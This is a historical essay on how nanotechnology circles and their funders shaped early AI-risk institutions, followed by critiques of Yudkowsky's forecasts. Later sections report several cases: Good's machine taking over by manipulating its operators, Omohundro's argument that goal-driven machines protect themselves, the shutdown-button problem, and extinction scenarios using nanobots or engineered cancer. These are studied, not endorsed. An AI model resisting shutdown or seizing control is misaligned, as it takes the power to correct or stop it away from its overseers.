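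Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part of their case from a small body of writing on nanotechnology and war, much of which Foresight had published or hosted. In his plan for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky named three sources whose arguments about nanotechnological war had convinced him: Gubrud's paper, an essay called *MNT and the World System*, and a discussion on the Extropians list. He added that he had been living with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven. Bostrom cited the first two sources in 2002, along with a briefing that Drexler wrote for Foresight in 1988 and a paper on global security from a 1995 Foresight conference.

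### Foresight's associates

The Foresight Institute called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate on its news site, Nanodot, when it passed on his announcement that the Singularity Institute had obtained tax-exempt status and could accept tax-deductible donations. This is good evidence that he was connected to Foresight, because Foresight was describing one of its own associates. But it gave the same title to Kurzweil and to John Gilmore, a campaigner for free speech online, so the title does not show that Yudkowsky worked for Foresight or helped run it.

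The announcement ended by reminding readers to attend the "Singularity SIG" (special interest group) at that weekend's Foresight Gathering. The post is undated, but other items on the page come from late 2000 and early 2001, and Bostrom presented his paper to a special interest group at the April gathering, so the two meetings probably took place on the same weekend and may have been the same session. Either way, people who wanted to discuss superhuman AI had a regular place to do so at a nanotechnology meeting. The Singularity Institute was also starting to look beyond Foresight's audience by promoting Friendly AI to other AI projects.

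In a ZDNet article quoted on Nanodot, Minsky agreed that robots might soon drive humanity extinct and said he was encouraging AI experts to take part in Foresight's work. Someone signing as "CP", presumably Christine Peterson, added that readers could do so on Nanodot or at the next gathering. It is unknown how many did. The invitation shows that Foresight wanted to discuss the dangers of AI in their own right, and that Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought it a suitable place to do so.

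### An example for a new institute

When Yudkowsky was planning his own institute, he found it surprisingly hard to learn what a non-profit costs to run, so he used Foresight as a rough guide. It had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999, not counting its European branch. He expected an institute with one or two projects to need between $100,000 and $1 million. To get started he wanted about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could last at least three years.

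He planned to use the same kind of charitable status as Foresight and the Extropy Institute, but they were educational charities and he wanted a scientific one that would write software. He saw little reason to have paying members, and he thought no reasonable membership fee could pay for changing the world. He guessed that the older institutes had begun by collecting fees to pay for a newsletter, which a free mailing list could now replace.

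Yudkowsky looked to rich donors to fund the institute. He had read that even charities that ask for small gifts usually get 80 percent of their money from a few large donors, and he wanted the institute to become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire" in Silicon Valley. He imagined Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, giving $10 million, which would pay for full-time programmers, professional writers and conventions. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion, the institute would definitely reach the Singularity and might do so before a nanowar. The first money came from people closer to him, Brian and Sabine Atkins.

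Yudkowsky also took Drexler as a personal model, writing that he hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". He wrote that an endorsement from Drexler might help the institute get to know the laboratories trying to build assemblers, and in June 2001 Drexler endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky also expected Zyvex to make any nanocomputers it developed available to fellow transhumanists.

The plan is therefore strong evidence that the nanotechnologists influenced how Yudkowsky thought about his career, his institute and the deadline it faced, but much weaker evidence that they influenced his ideas about how to build a mind. He looked for those ideas to Lenat, Douglas Hofstadter and David Marr, who all worked on AI or the mind.

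### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute eventually found a large Silicon Valley donor in Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune at the payments company PayPal and invested early in Facebook. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a life-extension website, he put up $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations to the institute. He also joined its advisory board and took part in the Singularity Summit at Stanford that May. In 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. If other donors matched all of it, the drive raised $800,000, near the top of the range Yudkowsky had expected to need for one or two projects. The profile puts the Thiel Foundation's total gifts to the institute at more than $1,627,000.

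Other sources confirm that Thiel supported the institute, but the sums are less certain because the website does not document them. A speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, describes him as funding the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and does not mention safety. According to the Live Forever Club profile, he believes a singularity is desirable. He may have given money because he wanted advanced AI, not because he feared it. That motive would fit the institute's original purpose better than its later one.

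Thiel also gave money to Foresight. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* describes an evening in San Francisco, during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, when he asked a couple of hundred wealthy guests to support eight organisations. They included Foresight, the Singularity Institute and Humanity Plus, a transhumanist group, as well as groups that wanted to reverse ageing or build cities at sea. Each organisation had about five minutes to present its work, and Thiel's foundation offered to match up to $1,000 from each guest to each organisation.

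Peterson, by then Foresight's president, planned to talk about the medical and environmental benefits of nanotechnology. Nothing in the account suggests that she presented nanotechnology as a reason to worry about AI. Thiel seems to have supported both organisations because he liked ambitious technologies that most people found strange. His gifts aren't evidence that Foresight introduced him to Yudkowsky, or that either organisation got its ideas from the other.

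The Singularity Summits brought the institute's staff, its donors and the public together. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported on a panel at the 2009 summit with Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing. Asked when he had realised he wanted to change the world, Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from an early age, and that it was natural to get on board once he learned about the Singularity. Yudkowsky said that once he realised there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world.

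Those two answers could come from people who wanted quite different things from AI, and a meeting named after the Singularity suited both. In 2012 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, bought the summit's name from the institute. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* mentions the sale. In that exchange, a New York Times reporter was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out to create a community worried about AI and had succeeded. One participant asks why Kurzweil did not have the same effect, although his work fits the reporter's comparison with religion much better. Kurzweil also had meetings, readers and rich supporters, so these alone cannot explain why Yudkowsky's concern spread.

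### From nanotechnology policy to the Singularity Institute

Michael Vassar, the institute's president, moderated the 2009 panel. He had previously worked on nanotechnology policy. According to the *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, he went to Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry and soon discovered organised transhumanism and molecular nanotechnology. The page quotes an article in which he argued that companies would probably develop nanotechnology much more slowly than the value of its products would suggest, partly because any particular attempt might fail. He therefore took nanotechnology seriously but did not expect it as soon as Yudkowsky had in 2000.

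Vassar raised money for the Singularity Institute before he ran it. The Lifeboat Foundation credits him with a $200,000 challenge grant in the summer of 2007, which may have been either Thiel's half of that year's matching fund or the other half.

Vassar announced his presidency of MIRI in *Introducing Myself* (2009), a letter to supporters that now appears under the institute's later name. He wrote that he had been interested in the safety of new technologies for more than ten years, concentrating on advanced nanotechnology and AI. He had taken part in Foresight conferences, SL4, *Overcoming Bias* and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He had also written a paper with Freitas on the risks of molecular manufacturing, and a report for the center's task force on what would happen if companies developed it.

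This is one of the strongest personal links between the two fields, because Vassar described it himself at the time and named his publications. But he does not say that worrying about nanotechnology led him to worry about AI, and he may have come to both through transhumanism.

Some of Vassar's plans look more like technology policy than programming. He wanted to survey experts about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Researchers at the institute were also finishing a program that would find contradictions in a person's estimates about future technologies. For example, someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of assemblers by a certain date, and is sure that assemblers would lead to uploading by then, cannot consistently give uploading only a 20 percent chance. Vassar's background may have made him value this work. But the institute had already changed its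 mission in 2007, and some of the work had begun before he took charge, so he doesn't deserve all the credit.

Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) came out on 11 February, five days before Vassar's letter. Hall had been writing about the ethics of machines since at least 2000, and Foresight listed AI and machine ethics among his subjects. His presidency overlapped with that of Vassar, who had written about nanotechnology policy and now led the AI institute. Vassar remained president there until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*.

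### The introduction to DeepMind

Vassar's letter also mentions Shane Legg, whose *Machine Super-Intelligence* had won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian branch. Vassar wanted to find more outside scholars like Legg and support them with grants. In 2010, after the prize, Legg co-founded DeepMind, the London company that became one of the leading AI laboratories.

Yudkowsky then helped DeepMind make contact with Thiel, according to an AI-generated abstract of Hagey (2025), an article about Thiel, Yudkowsky and Sam Altman. Also according to the abstract, Thiel later talked to Altman about DeepMind's progress, and these conversations contributed to the idea for OpenAI. An AI-generated abstract is a weak source for who introduced whom, but Yudkowsky's role is easier to believe because the prize to Legg shows that the institute already knew at least one of DeepMind's founders.

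If the account is right, the institute affected the growth of AI companies by putting people in touch with each other, possibly more than it did through any of its papers in those years. The account does not show that DeepMind adopted Yudkowsky's ideas about friendliness, let alone his old fear of a nanowar. The result is also odd given that Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that a Friendly AI had to come before somebody else's careless project. According to the same abstract, Thiel's support for Yudkowsky unintentionally helped apocalyptic ideas about AI to spread.

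### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's institute at Oxford had a different funder, James Martin, who had grown rich in the computer business and written books about the future. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom had heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement. People at the institute liked to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom recalls no single turning point. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

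Nanotechnologists had no visible role in this, but former list members contributed much to what followed. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, one of his first hires, had both been Extropians. Sandberg started work in January 2006, and the two lodged in the philosopher Derek Parfit's house. The institute's early work was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, which was closer to the optimistic side of transhumanism than to grey goo or hostile AI. But Bostrom had also named global catastrophic risks as one of its three lines of work, along with enhancement and better methods for studying large questions, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

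The institute also helped the old arguments reach new readers. It appears to have supported Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* at the beginning. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors. At least five of them (Bostrom, Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky) had been regulars on the Extropians list, and others were academic philosophers and economists. The institute sponsored the launch of LessWrong in February 2009, although according to Timelines Wiki it contributed little directly. The overlap with the Extropians list is more informative than usual here, because Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their dispute from that list on *Overcoming Bias*.

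Drexler also joined the institute and stayed until it closed in April 2024. Ough calls him an early hire but gives no year. Timelines Wiki aims to record every research fellow, but it has no entry for Drexler's arrival in the first five years. The omission proves little, because it has none for Toby Ord either, whom Ough counts among Bostrom's first choices. Drexler's job shows that his connection with Bostrom lasted, but it cannot be the source of the institute's interest in AI, because Bostrom had been citing Drexler and writing about superintelligence for years before the institute existed.

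The link to the AI industry became much stronger after Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, which grew out of one chapter of a planned book on catastrophic risks. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the danger of AI, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly praised it. Musk later gave the institute money, which Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The praise shows that people with the power to start and fund AI companies had read Bostrom and taken him seriously, which is better evidence of influence than an introduction or a shared mailing list. But the book was about AI, and a reader could accept its main argument without believing in assemblers.

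Two researchers who spent time at the institute, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. AI companies now use the method to train all the major language models. Ough connects the two researchers to the institute, but not to anything the Extropians or Foresight had written.

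## How much AI risk thinking owes to nanotechnology circles

Many of the people who founded or paid for the first AI risk institutions knew the nanotechnologists, but they could have found their arguments about AI elsewhere, because most of the basic ones were in print before the Foresight Institute existed.

### Arguments that came first

Muehlhauser collected the early arguments in his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before his better-known paper and 27 years before *Engines of Creation*. He thought it might lead to a utopia or to human extinction, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people, which is the central idea of Friendly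 AI.

Cade argued in 1966 that a country led by a superior machine would dominate the world, so its rivals would have to hand power to machines too. He expected this to end in "a single supreme central authority", which is close to Bostrom's singleton. Wiener is missing from the timeline, but he warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. Vinge's 1993 paper, which introduced many Extropians to the Singularity, drew heavily on Good.

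These writers were not all independent of one another, since Good had worked for Turing during the Second World War, but none of them relied on Drexler's work to arrive at their concerns about AI.

Even the argument for hurrying to build AI had a predecessor. In 1988 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that people had little choice about building them, because a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually destroy a culture that did not keep growing in ability. But none of these dangers had a deadline. If a deadly asteroid arrives once every hundred million years on average, putting off AI for twenty years adds a risk of about one in five million. If a nanowar is expected within fifteen years, the same delay looks fatal. The nanotechnologists therefore gave Yudkowsky his reason to hurry, though not the idea that AI could protect people from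 other dangers.

Nanotechnology circles also supplied a fast way for a program to act on the physical world. In 1970 Good imagined a machine that took over by giving advice. It would recommend its own operators, preferably older men who did not worry about losing their jobs, and see that they were well paid. Later it would replace them with robots. It would have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. All this would take years and need people's cooperation at nearly every step. An AI with a molecular assembler would not need that cooperation, so the events in Yudkowsky's 1999 scenario could take a single afternoon.

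Some of the resemblance between grey goo and an intelligence explosion may come from an older source. In the late 1940s von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive". He was thinking about automata that reproduce, so both the replicator and the self-improving machine fit his description, and neither idea had to come from the other.

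### What the histories are for

A reader told Muehlhauser that his timeline had probably not been worth the effort. He answered that history can reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He used published papers, books and novels, which suit that purpose but omit most of what happened on mailing lists. He also left out Drexler's 1986 warnings about AI. Another reader complained that the list contained no sceptics. The complaint was fair, because a record of who first stated each worry cannot show how many experts found it unconvincing.

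*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) goes from Good and Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom without discussing the Foresight Institute or the Extropians. The chapter aims to show how speculation became an academic subject, so it naturally relies on formal work. It dates the change to the 2000s, when researchers began to analyse AIs with decision theory and probability. It quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 remark about the physical power of the first self-improving AI, but does not mention the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky expected to provide much of that power.

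In *The TESCREAL bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) argue that much of the motive for building human-level AI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They think that people in these movements use the language of safety to avoid accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead of human-level AI.

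"The TESCREAL Bundle" relies partly on a table of who belongs to which movement. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, cautions that the claim is about ideologies, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to them. Affiliations do support part of the account. The Singularity Institute came out of Extropian circles and set out to build the AI it later feared, so the wish for AI and the worry about it developed together. But a shared ancestry in eugenics cannot explain why Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed in 1998 about whether a superintelligence would be kind. The acronym also leaves out nanotechnology, although nanotechnology gave the institute its first deadline.

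Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply from the same year, questions whether the label explains anything. A person can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism, let alone all seven beliefs. The science journalist Adam Becker makes a broader attack in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, arguing that Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence and life in space are implausible and mainly serve the billionaires who promote them. His argument might explain why these ideas attracted money after 2000, but it is less helpful for understanding the 1990s, when most of the people arguing about them had very little money.

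An earlier critic, Dale Carrico, objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology. In the comments on Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader who agreed with some of the criticism restated it in ten points. According to this reader, Carrico thought Drexler's followers neglected the politics that would decide who gained from advanced manufacturing. He also thought believers in the Singularity resembled a religious cult, and that their fear of superintelligent AI was a distorted form of ordinary worries about malicious software on networks. The reader found the last point baffling because a computer virus has no goals.

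Carrico's criticism depends mostly on how enthusiasts wrote and which beliefs they combined, such as the libertarianism of many Extropians. One of his supporters recalled an SL4 member saying he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and said nobody on the list had found this odd. The supporter was quoting from memory and declined to look up the message. If the story is accurate, it is good evidence that some members badly overestimated how easy AI was in 2004. But the first reader pointed out that environmentalism and socialism can also look like religions, and people still have to examine their claims.

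The participants give a more flattering account. Mindplex calls the Extropians list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism and describes the January 2026 debate as a revival at which the same people discussed the same issues. The writer was celebrating a movement he belongs to, but what the participants said supports him. They were still having the nanotechnologists' argument about control, although it no longer depended on assemblers. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. Bostrom had made a similar case in 2002 for using force against states that developed assemblers without controls. Others in the debate preferred a "technological immune system" made of many imperfect defences. Drexler had also compared active shields to an immune system.

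### The track-record argument

Yudkowsky's critics can easily point to his old forecasts. He wrongly expected a nanowar before 2015, so they can ask why anyone should trust him when he says that AI will kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) made the most careful version of this argument in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*.

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worried that newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky, who had begun to write as though extinction were virtually certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high. He claimed that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

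Garfinkel's first two examples of overconfidence were the nanotechnology forecast and the Singularity Institute's early date for its own AI. He added Flare, a programming language the institute wanted for its AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could, and Garfinkel thought this claim showed the same overconfidence.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that needed little computing power. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that this sounded wrong unless it meant the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, or one roughly every two and a half hours. Drexler's 1986 replicator would double much faster than that. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to consider such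 a number because of the arithmetic of self-copying machines, since nothing in the economy could double that often without them.

The forecast about computing power has held up poorly, since modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. How sudden the later stages will be is a separate question, and Garfinkel's judgment on it dates from 2022.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel also gave himself about a 50 percent chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post.

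Shariatmadari (2025) was less careful in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, writing in the Guardian that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the passage Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky gave 2010 as his guess for when nanotechnology would arrive. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain after that, but allowed for repeated cycles of war and recovery before people either died out or built a superintelligence.

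Yudkowsky was wrong about the date, but because nobody built an assembler, his view of how dangerous assemblers would be was never tested. In 2015, the last year of his forecast, Beckstead found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the technology and little academic attention to it. The missed date is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's other dates, and perhaps his expectation that progress becomes explosive once somebody crosses a threshold, which he assumed about both nanotechnology and AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt his views on what an AI with a bad goal would do, and it has no bearing on the views of Good or Turing, who did not forecast a nanowar.

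Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. That matters if he learned from the mistake, but a failed forecast still counts as a failure after its author withdraws it. Garfinkel had looked for an account of what Yudkowsky had learned and found mainly explanations of why he had been slow to worry about AI. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts about his youth fit that description.

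In an essay on forecasting AI, Yudkowsky made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted nanowar before 2015. He wrote that in 1999 he had not yet read the research on biases in judgement, and that almost nobody was attaching probabilities to forecasts. He joked that he had not yet told people to do so, although Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific theories since 1990. Yudkowsky admitted his error only in general terms, and did not explain why he had taken progress in moving single atoms as a sign that assemblers were close.

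Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, answered Garfinkel differently. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, because only cautious people who avoid large claims have no large mistakes on their record. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still take his general view of the problem seriously.

Rohin Shah, another researcher, objected that the exact probability matters a great deal. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, but in half of them if the chance is 50 percent. The probability therefore affects decisions about whether to fund work on pandemics.

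Ngo replied with a calculation about whether to fund a project that depends on Yudkowsky being right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks his key claims are 90 percent likely to be true and everyone else says 10 percent. Halve his figure to allow for overconfidence, and give it 30 percent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The project then looks about twice as promising as it would if donors ignored him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely settled a grant decision. The two calculations concern different choices, so both can be right. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker. He argued only that originality is a poor reason to adopt someone's probabilities, and the replies do not refute that.

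Shariatmadari conceded that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, but it does affect how much weight to give the number of people who believe it. Ten researchers who all worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky are weaker evidence than ten who reached that worry independently. Turing and Wiener provide some independent support, because they reached similar worries before there were any nanotechnologists to learn from.

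### Whether the case still needs nanotechnology

Much of the current case for AI risk does not mention assemblers. Burden describes an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. A machine cannot make paperclips or cure cancer once somebody switches it off, and it can usually do more with more resources.

Nate Soares and colleagues examined what happens if designers give such a machine a shutdown button. The designers must decide how much the machine should value being shut down compared with carrying on. It will try to stop people from pressing the button if that value is too low, and try to make them press it if the value is too high. Designers might try to make the machine indifferent, but then it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go extremely well. This problem comes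 from the machine's goals, so it would exist even if Smalley was right about assemblers.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky still used nanotechnology to explain how a machine that resisted people might defeat them. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses his scenario. In it, an AI builds artificial bacteria that are made of diamond-like material and copy themselves using sunlight. He called this a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and probably something worse. But nobody has shown that these bacteria are possible, which they must be for the scenario to be a lower bound.

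Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies less on nanotechnology. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the first part explains why superintelligence would be dangerous, the second tells a concrete story of how everyone might die, and the third proposes solutions. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the story is about a fictional company called Galvanic, whose AI, Sable, kills humanity with a form of cancer engineered in a laboratory, targeting AI researchers first.

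The cancer in the book's scenario does not require a molecular assembler, so a reader who agrees with Smalley that assemblers are impossible can still take the story seriously. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treated custom-made proteins as a first step towards molecular machines, whereas in the book engineered biology is the weapon.

A deadly disease is a more believable means of killing than assemblers, but unlike them it couldn't replace everything that people do for an AI. The AI would still need somebody, or a great many robots, to run the power stations and repair the computers. It would also have to predict how the disease would behave in billions of different bodies, with few chances to test it unnoticed. This is Drexler's problem of design ahead applied to medicine, where simulations are less reliable than they are for simple rigid machines.

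A reader can reject the cancer story and still accept the first part of the book, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the rules of chess ensure that a winning position can arise from the opening. If every specific route to extinction turned out to have a serious obstacle, the general argument would still give reason for fear, but not for near certainty that everyone would die.

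### Drexler's different conclusion

Drexler has thought about AI and assemblers for longer than almost anyone, and he sees the danger differently from Yudkowsky. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he described general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. AI can also develop new services, so it could speed up its own progress without a single machine that has long-term goals and rewrites itself.

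This collection of AI services is close to the "technical AI" of *Engines of Creation*. Yudkowsky instead put the same loop of improvement inside a single seed AI. The difference matters a great deal because, with a collection of services, nobody has to guess at ultimate goals, and people can inspect the work as it passes from one service to the next.

Drexler also rejected the argument that opened Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on AI risk. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average value of some measure of success. Yudkowsky inferred from this theorem that advanced AIs would behave as if determined to achieve a goal. Critics, including Shah, replied that almost any behaviour maximises something if the measure can be chosen afterwards, so the theorem is little help in predicting what real machines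 will do. Garfinkel found this objection convincing, although other researchers still defend a version of Yudkowsky's argument.

In his 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler argued that people expect machines to want to survive and compete because the only minds they have known evolved. Omohundro's argument does not depend on evolution, since a machine with any long-term goal would have a practical reason to survive. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will give powerful machines such goals. Drexler showed that they don't have to, but they may do so anyway because a system that can plan and act on its own needs much less supervision.

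A world of obedient AI services would still face the older danger of an arms race, which is now Drexler's main subject. He is a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, where he studies how AI could change manufacturing and international security. He has written about cooperative security and about structured transparency, which would let rivals check particular facts about each other without revealing everything. In 1986 he wanted the democracies to build a comfortable lead and then a shield, but he now puts more hope in arrangements that rivals could accept together.

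Drexler has not given up on nanotechnology. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), a blog post by someone who attended the launch, describes a free program for designing the products of what he now calls "generative nanotechnology". Almost forty years later, this is still design ahead, because there is no assembler to build the products. His calmer view of AI therefore did not come from losing faith in nanotechnology, which had once made Yudkowsky want to hurry.
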